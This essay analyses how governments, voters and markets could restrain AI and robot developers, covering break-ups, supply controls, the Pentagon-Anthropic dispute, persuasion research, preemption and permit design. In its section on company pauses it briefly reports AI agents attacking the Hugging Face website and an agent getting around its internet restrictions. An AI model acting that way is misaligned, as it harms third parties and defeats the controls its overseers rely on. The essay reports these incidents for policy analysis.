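The break-up of Standard Oil did little harm to the company's owners at first. Shareholders received shares in all the new companies, the shares soon rose in value, and John D. Rockefeller became richer. The new companies mostly kept to their own regions and began to compete seriously only later.

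AT&T is the more encouraging case. It had about a million employees and ran a service that the whole country depended on, yet the telephones kept working through its break-up. Long-distance calls became much cheaper as rivals grew. Local service stayed a monopoly for years, and some of the pieces eventually merged again. One of the seven regional firms bought its former parent in 2005 and is now called AT&T.

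In the Google case, the government asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines during the case. Both sides appealed. In November 2025, the FTC lost a separate case it had filed five years earlier against Meta, Facebook's owner. The judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, if it ever had one, because of competition from TikTok.

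Courts would probably struggle even more to keep up with robots. If a developer's fleet doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after a five-year lawsuit and 512 times as large after a nine-year one. But the developer might have lost its lead by then, as many dominant technology companies have, which would have made the lawsuit unnecessary.

An AI developer would be easier to break up than an oil company in one respect, because both halves could have a complete copy of the model. A regulator could then stop one company's robots and leave the other's working, but both fleets would start with the same hidden faults and become real substitutes only as their software diverged. Competition might also lead the two companies to take more risks than a secure monopoly would. It may make more sense to separate the company that develops the model from the one that operates the robots, because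 the operator could then refuse a dangerous update and switch developers if necessary.

### Chips, magnets, joints and grid connections

Developers need physical supplies, and a few governments control several of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. The restrictions have made training large models harder for Chinese developers but haven't stopped them, and Chinese companies still make most of the world's humanoid robots. A chip embargo also doesn't affect chips already installed in robots.

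China has similar power over robot parts. Tesla still faces limits on its supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets for the Optimus robot's motors, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a set of actuators, the units that move a humanoid's joints, cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. At those prices, a company that built a million robots a year would pay $36 billion more a year if it had to buy every set outside China. It could still build them if other suppliers could make enough actuators.

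China will require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). The thresholds include a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries, a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour and a range of at least 15 kilometres. The wording excludes some two-legged robots, so it isn't clear how many complete humanoids will need a licence.

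The rules on parts and software may matter more to foreign developers. A joint designed for a controlled robot needs a licence if it can exert both more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight. The controls also cover operating systems, simulators and training systems for all legged robots, along with technology for hands and navigation.

China's robotics export controls are officially about military technology, but *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests they could also signal that China means to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage. That would restrain American and European developers, but for China's purposes. American voters couldn't use the controls to make Tesla fix its robots, for example, because they have no say in whether the Chinese commerce ministry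 withholds magnets. They can put pressure on Chinese developers through the US government, which banned foreign models of humanoid and four-legged robots in July, according to UA.News.

Electricity is easier for local people to control, because a data centre is in a fixed place. Texas paused data-centre connections in August 2026. Such a pause limits how fast a developer can grow, but data centres that already have power keep running. The developer can also build in another state or generate its own electricity with gas turbines.

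Withholding supplies generally works best against a company that is still expanding, because a large existing fleet wears out slowly. If a million humanoids have 20 motors each, a motor lasts five years on average, and no new ones are available, the owners could keep most of the robots going by taking motors from the others. The fleet would shrink by about 18% a year and take roughly three and a half years to halve. That is far too slow for an emergency, but it would give the developer good reason to negotiate. Cutting off electricity to the data centres would be faster, but by then those data centres might be running robots in hospitals.

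### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments are also customers and can stop buying. In 2026 the American government tried to use this power to change the terms on which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied the military.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for either, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

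On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

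Hegseth's announcement put much more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the contract alone, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said the formal designation was much narrower than the announcement and affected only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition.

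The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have reached different results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order other companies to boycott it. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
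- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

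The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in military work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

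People disagree about whether this was society restraining a developer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. On that view, an elected government was refusing to let a company decide how the army fights. But the government was also pressing the company to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and limits like these might one day hinder a ruler with a robot army. A government can therefore withhold contracts either to restrain a developer or to make it drop its own safeguards.

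By late November, the government hadn't made Anthropic drop the two restrictions. Hegseth said that many other suppliers would accept his terms, but the government still needed Claude. The Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, reported that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was using it in its bombing campaign in Iran weeks after the ban. The more deeply a government builds one developer's AI into its work, the longer it needs to stop using it, and the weaker its threat to leave is until then.

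### When a company seems too costly to punish

The dependence that slowed the Pentagon's exit could also protect a developer from every other kind of pressure. If hospitals relied on a developer's robots, a fine that bankrupted the developer would force them to close beds, just as an order to stop the robots would. The developer could therefore expect the government to settle for a mild penalty.

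This has already happened with banks. In 2012 HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. The next year the American attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the economy. Prosecutors had reason to be careful, because when they charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, in 2002, its clients left and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later.

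But a government can punish a company's owners and managers while its service continues, by putting the service under new control. Bank regulators call this resolution. On 25 September 2008 they seized Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase the same evening. The branches opened the next morning with all deposits intact, but shareholders lost almost everything. If there is no buyer, regulators can run a failed bank through a temporary company, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

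The same approach could work for the hospitals' robots. The authorities would take over the developer on a Friday evening and dismiss the managers who had defied the regulator. On Monday the robots would clean wards and deliver medicines as usual. A government that could do this could punish the company without ruining patients' care, so the company would have to take the government's threats seriously.

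To keep the robots working, the new managers would need the model, the secret keys that authorise updates, and the computers that run it all. They would also need the engineers to stay. The engineers are likely to do so if they are still paid, but less likely if they think the takeover is an abuse of power. If the developer is foreign, a local authority could seize its offices and repair shops but not its servers. A bank regulator can usually find another bank to take over a failed bank's accounts, but very few companies could run a fleet of humanoids designed by someone else.

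Governments may also be too afraid of the consequences to carry out a plan they have prepared. Swiss regulators had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks. When the bank was about to fail in March 2023, they feared that following the plan would cause a financial crisis, so they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with large public guarantees. Shareholders lost most of their money and the bank's services continued, but Switzerland now has a single giant bank that would be even harder to let fail.

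Resolution works best when the problem is the people in charge. Washington Mutual's deposits were safe once another bank backed them. But if the robots drop patients because of a fault in the model, a new owner would inherit the fault. It might be more willing to fix the model, but until it did, the hospitals would still have to choose between using dangerous robots and closing beds.

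## Whether voters and legislatures can still act against the developers

A regulator can fine a robot developer, close a market to it or take it over only if a legislature has granted those powers and officials are willing to use them. In a democracy, this usually takes four steps: people become worried, some of them organise and demand a law, a legislature passes it, and officials enforce it. A developer can avoid restraint by blocking any one of these steps.

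Suppose each step has a 70% chance of succeeding during any two-year Congress. All four then succeed 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If the developer can lower the chance of one step to 10%, the public's overall chance falls to about 3%. But the public can try again after every election. Over five Congresses, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 75% if the developer doesn't interfere and 16% if it does. The steps aren't independent, since one frightening accident could make all four easier. And a law passed in the fifth Congress would come up to ten years late, when hospitals and ports may depend on the machines.

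### Public concern and persuasive AI

American voters are still worried about AI. Two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 elections thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of this concern is about electricity prices rather than robots.

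A developer could try to use AI itself to change people's minds. The best evidence that this might work comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

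| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had cash bonuses, paid research time, a say in which issues to argue, and a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

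In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

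The study does not show that AI can swing an election, because it did not measure how anyone voted. Its participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention, and it covered policies rather than candidates. In earlier experiments on candidates, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States changed how they said they would vote after talking to a partisan chatbot, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, one of the senior researchers, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

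Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks the hard part of persuading people with AI is getting their attention. If a campaign got 5% of voters to talk with a persuasive AI and the effects matched Hackenburg and colleagues' results, voters' average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies.

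Wide deployment could weaken that reassurance. A family that talks to its home robot every day is already giving it attention, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations make the effect last. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can also decide which positions their models will argue for. A developer with robots in ten million homes could instruct them to criticise a proposed recall. The developer would be taking a serious risk, though, because any owner could record the robot and give the recording to a journalist.

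### Election money

People who want stricter rules also have to get sympathetic candidates elected. A developer or its investors can make this harder by spending heavily against those candidates, which may frighten other politicians.

Election spending by two groups with AI industry funding tested in 2026 whether voters and legislatures could still act against the developers. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation. It had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First favours stricter oversight, and Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that its political committee raised.

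| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. NDTV Profit notes that many of them had little record on AI. The group also lost one of the year's most surprising races, in South Carolina, after spending more than $4 million on a Republican senator. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. But Bores lost in June even though Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one on the race.

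The results don't suggest that AI money can simply buy Congress. Democrats won both chambers, and several of them campaigned against data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both AI groups had by then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. The Democratic wave had many causes, so it isn't clear how much of it was a vote for regulating AI.

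The industry could afford to spend far more. Leading the Future's $54 million equals about seven hours of OpenAI's reported revenue. Much of Public First's money came from a developer, Anthropic, so it isn't purely public pressure. A legislator who owes a seat to that money could be reluctant to restrain Anthropic, even if Anthropic sincerely wants stricter rules.

### Federal preemption of state laws

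American states have passed most of the country's AI laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer that loses in the states can ask Congress for preemption, which bars state and local governments from making their own rules.

The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules are expensive and sometimes contradictory. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave the example of laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also said the costs fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different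 approaches and act while Congress does nothing.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal broadband money unavailable to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation. Its framework would let states keep their general consumer and fraud laws and their say over where data centres go, but would bar them from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

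For robots, much would depend on where the line is drawn between development and use. California's freeway ban on Waymo looks like a rule about use. A law requiring every robot to accept a regulator's stop command might count as a rule about development, because the developer would have to build the command into the robot's software.

A bipartisan draft bill in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). As a concession to the companies' critics, it would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A $1 million penalty is about half of one percent of OpenAI's daily revenue.

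Two members of Congress introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. After the elections, one of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, announced a rewrite based on "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if the new Congress passes the bill, Trump could veto it, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

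Failed attempts at preemption can still have effects. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado had already delayed the original law, and its governor had doubted it from the start.

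State laws can also become entrenched. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said federal preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. Companies adapt to the state laws, and state officials acquire powers they don't want to lose. Delay can therefore strengthen public control if legislatures have already acted.

### What the states have passed

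Federal law could preempt parts of New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813. The three measures differ in how much they require of developers and in how developers responded to them.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, which drops the ban and caps the fines at $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law when Hochul signed it in December 2025, while also asking for a federal law. Even so, Leading the Future later campaigned against the bill's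 author.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state approve private, independent expert bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The bill, sponsored by the non-profit Fathom, could give the state expertise it can't easily hire. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

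The companies' support for the RAISE Act could mean that they accept reasonable rules, or that the law requires little that they weren't already doing. California's SB 1047 was stricter. For example, it would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Companies still lose sometimes. In Connecticut, Schruers' trade group opposed a broad AI bill and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it in 2026. Legislatures can still regulate developers, although Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) quotes a former CIA technology chief who thinks Silicon Valley's power now rivals a government's. Legislatures have more often required developers to publish and report information than given officials the power to stop a dangerous system.

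### Regulatory capture

A developer that loses in the legislature can still try to influence the officials who enforce the law. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally ends this way, because an industry cares more than the public does about the rules that govern it and so works harder to shape them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railroad commission, because he expected it to satisfy the public while gradually adopting the railroads' point of view.

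*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people diagnose capture far too readily. Olney's letter shows only what one lawyer predicted. Establishing capture, the book says, requires explaining what the public interest required, then showing that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. A rule that benefits a company may also serve the public.

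They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than none. If a regulator of robots gives a developer an extra year to fix a faulty gripper but still requires the repair, that is at most weak capture, and abolishing the regulator would make things worse.

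A recent American case shows how hard the test is to pass. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that they suspected of smuggling restricted AI chips to China. After lawyers for Nvidia, which made the chips, contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Nobody has shown that the lawyers caused the transfer, and the Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, though the sequence of events looks like capture. In November 2026, after the story became a scandal, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed.

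Experts on AI policy worry about capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others), 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named influence over academic research. These are informed opinions about how companies exert influence, and they don't measure how often the companies succeed.

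*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used public records to examine whether companies could capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 possible federal AI rules and other requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow capture. However, it measured the evidence in comments rather than their influence, and a company with private access to officials may not need to cite evidence publicly.

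Writers also disagree about who would capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom could press a central regulator to protect them. A regulator under their influence might keep useful robots out of hospitals, which would restrain developers but not necessarily benefit the public.

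Wide deployment would probably increase the risk that developers capture their regulators. A regulator that needs a developer's data to understand how its robots work, and the developer's cooperation to keep hospitals open, has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with it. But more companies and people, including hospitals, insurers and injured patients, would also have an interest in the regulator's decisions, and they could push back.

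### Pauses and promises by the companies

In 2026 developers sometimes paused training without any law requiring it. After its agents attacked the Hugging Face website in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use that involved tools.

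These pauses are weak evidence that society can restrain developers, because no authority ordered them and the companies decide when they end. The same was true of Waymo's freeway halt in May. Outside pressure may have contributed, since the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies and Congress was angry about the attack. But a company might well have paused anyway to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers.

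The pauses show that stopping is possible. A legislator who hears that a compulsory two-week halt would ruin the industry can now point out that OpenAI survived a pause of that length. But pausing training is much easier than stopping a fleet of robots, because nobody loses a robot they rely on.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Companies have most reason to cut corners in a close race, so the exception covers one of the situations in which the public would most need the promise. Anthropic's later pause shows that it may still choose to stop, but the public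 can't count on it.

Some pressure comes from inside the industry. AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Like the Google employees who objected to the drone contract, they have leverage while developers still need their skills. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

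On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It could still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do. The commission might have a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably not against one whose auditor was merely lenient.

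### If rival countries don't restrain their developers

Companies say they can't stop while competitors continue, and governments say the same about other countries. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued for preempting state rules partly on the grounds that they could make America lose its lead in the AI race. If the argument is right, a government would be unwilling to restrain its developers even if voters won every domestic fight.

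Suppose two countries each decide whether to make their developers test a powerful new model for six months. A country that skips testing while its rival tests gains five points, and the rival loses five. Skipping also leads to accidents, which lower the country's own score by three points and its rival's by two.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Country tests** | 0 | −7 |
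| **Country skips testing** | 2 | −5 |

Each country scores two points higher by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and end up at −5, although both could have had zero.

This result depends on accidents at home doing less harm than the competitive advantage is worth. If accidents lose the country six points instead of three, it does one point better by testing, even if its rival never tests. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth for most robots. A humanoid robot that drops patients mainly hurts people in the country where it works, and a government that makes the developer fix it gives up very little to a foreign power. The argument from competition is much stronger for military systems and for models that speed up AI research, where a short lead might matter a lot.

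China also restrains its AI developers, which counts against the idea that rivals never do. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their custom agents before the deadline, according to the South China Morning Post. The Chinese government may care more about political control than safety, but developers there still have to obey.

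A country with a large market can also require every robot sold there to pass the same tests, so that foreign developers gain no advantage over domestic ones in that market. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Such rules wouldn't affect a foreign army or laboratory that sells nothing abroad, and domestic developers could still lose customers in countries with looser rules.

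The two leading countries also share some interests. Neither wants an AI agent to break into its hospitals or a criminal to take over its robots. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

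Neither country agreed to slow down or to limit its developers, so the dialogue doesn't yet change the choices in the table. Talks like these can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away. A government that agreed to delay training a model would find it much harder to check that its rival was doing the same.

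## Measures that keep later restraint possible

A government can decide how its own hospitals, ports and roads come to rely on robots, even if it can't persuade a rival to slow down. Some measures are easy to adopt while robots are scarce and would make later restraint much easier. These measures can preserve legal authority over the robots, knowledge of what the robots are doing, the ability to replace their developer, the ability to do without them, or a public stake in the developer.

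### Permits that expire and fleets that grow in steps

California's robotaxi permits last until the DMV revokes them. If permits instead expired unless renewed, the company would have to make its case again, and its machines would have to stop operating if the regulator did nothing.

In July 2026 NHTSA gave a temporary permission of this kind to Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel. The exemption from ordinary car standards lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year (Reason, *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*, 2026). Zoox can't sell the cars to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops (Carrier Management, 2026).

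Zoox got its commercial exemption in stages. It first ran a demonstration fleet with free rides, under a letter in which NHTSA approved only the cars on an attached list. Adding another car, even of the same model, required a new request. The commercial exemption is looser, but it still limits how the cars may operate. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* says the agency will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a company can start work under its first authorization and ask for changes later.

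A regulator could also limit the size of a robot fleet based on how reliably its stop command works. If it allowed no more than 100 robots to keep running after the command, the largest permitted fleet would be 100 divided by the share of robots that fail to stop. In the earlier example of a million robots, 3.97% kept running, which would limit the fleet to about 2,500.

| Share that fails to stop | Largest permitted fleet |
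|---|---|
| 3.97% | About 2,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 million |

The developer could then expand its fleet as fast as it made the stop command more reliable. An allowance of 100 failures might suit heavy or armed robots, and a regulator could allow more for vacuum cleaners. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of robots fail, the regulator would need to see about 3,000 randomly chosen robots stop without a failure. It would have to test without warning, because otherwise the developer could make sure every robot was online that day.

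Aviation regulators have loosened restrictions in a similar way. American rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, regulators extended the limit for approved airlines to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

Expiry dates make investment riskier, because a hospital may not want robots that could lose their permit in two years. They can also be weaker than they appear. The licence for a reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, expired in 2013, but the law let the reactor keep running because its owner had applied for renewal in time. The regulator didn't renew the licence until 2018. A stricter law would have closed the reactor while officials were deciding, which could punish a safe operator for the regulator's delay.

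A legislature can add expiry dates after wide deployment, but refusing to renew would by then be much more disruptive. Driverless trucks may soon provide an example. A five-year exemption from the US trucking regulator lets them use warning beacons on the cab instead of the triangles that a driver must place on the road after stopping, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). The exemption expires on 7 October 2031. The regulator could easily let it lapse if only a few hundred trucks rely on it then, but probably won't if supermarkets depend on 100,000 such trucks.

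Companies can also put pressure on regulators by building products before they have permission. NHTSA plans to allow exemptions for cars that have already been built. A company could then build thousands of cars before applying, and a refusal would leave them all idle.

### Registers and incident reports

Texas keeps a register of autonomous vehicles. On 25 October, it included 970 Tesla robotaxis, 463 of them Cybercabs, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026). A regulator with a similar register of humanoid robots would know how many machines an order affects and whom to contact.

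The PIP breast implant scandal shows what can happen without a register. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 47,000 British women had PIP implants, but Britain had no working register of implants and had to search for affected patients through clinics, some of which had closed. The new register it opened in 2016 will help with future faulty implants but came too late for these women.

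Incident reports can reveal problems before they cause an accident. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others, and people who report can get some protection from penalties. A similar system for robots could collect reports from the remote operators and repair workers who see failures first.

Reports are useful only if someone reads them, so the main cost is staff. A register of home robots also raises privacy concerns, since the government would know which households have one. As a compromise, the developer could hold the addresses and the regulator could hold only serial numbers and software versions, with the regulator getting access to the addresses during a recall.

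Governments can start a robot registry and near-miss reporting after wide deployment, though both would have gaps. Connected robots can transmit their serial numbers, but offline robots can't, and their second-hand owners may never register them. Nobody could reconstruct the near misses from the years before reporting began.

### Replacing a company without losing the service

The hospitals in the earlier example relied on one developer's robots for 3,000 shifts a day and could find people for only 900 of them in the first week. If they had bought from several developers, they could have kept the other robots working. Suppose those robots can do 10% more than usual in an emergency:

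| Equal suppliers | Shifts lost when a regulator stops one | Extra robot shifts | Extra human shifts | Shifts left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,000 | 0 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Two | 1,500 | 150 | 900 | 450 |
| Three | 1,000 | 200 | 900 | 0 |

If the robots came from three suppliers, the regulator could ban all of one company's robots without forcing any beds to close. As with military robots, this works only if the suppliers use different AI models.

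Airlines have recently had to rely on this kind of diversity. The Airbus A320neo comes with engines from either Pratt & Whitney or CFM. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney found a flaw in the metal of some engine parts, and its parent company expected an average of about 350 aircraft to be out of service at a time through 2026. Aircraft with CFM engines kept flying. But an airline that had bought only Pratt & Whitney engines couldn't simply switch to CFM engines, because each aircraft is built for one or the other. Similarly, a hospital would get little immediate help from a rival developer whose robots had never learned the building's layout.

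A developer's service can also continue under new management, as a failed bank's does after resolution. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks have had to file plans for their own failure. A robot developer could file a similar plan and deposit its model, update keys and repair manuals with a trusted third party. That deposit would be extremely valuable to thieves, so protecting it would be expensive. Buying from three suppliers also costs more, because a hospital has to stock three sets of parts and may lose volume discounts.

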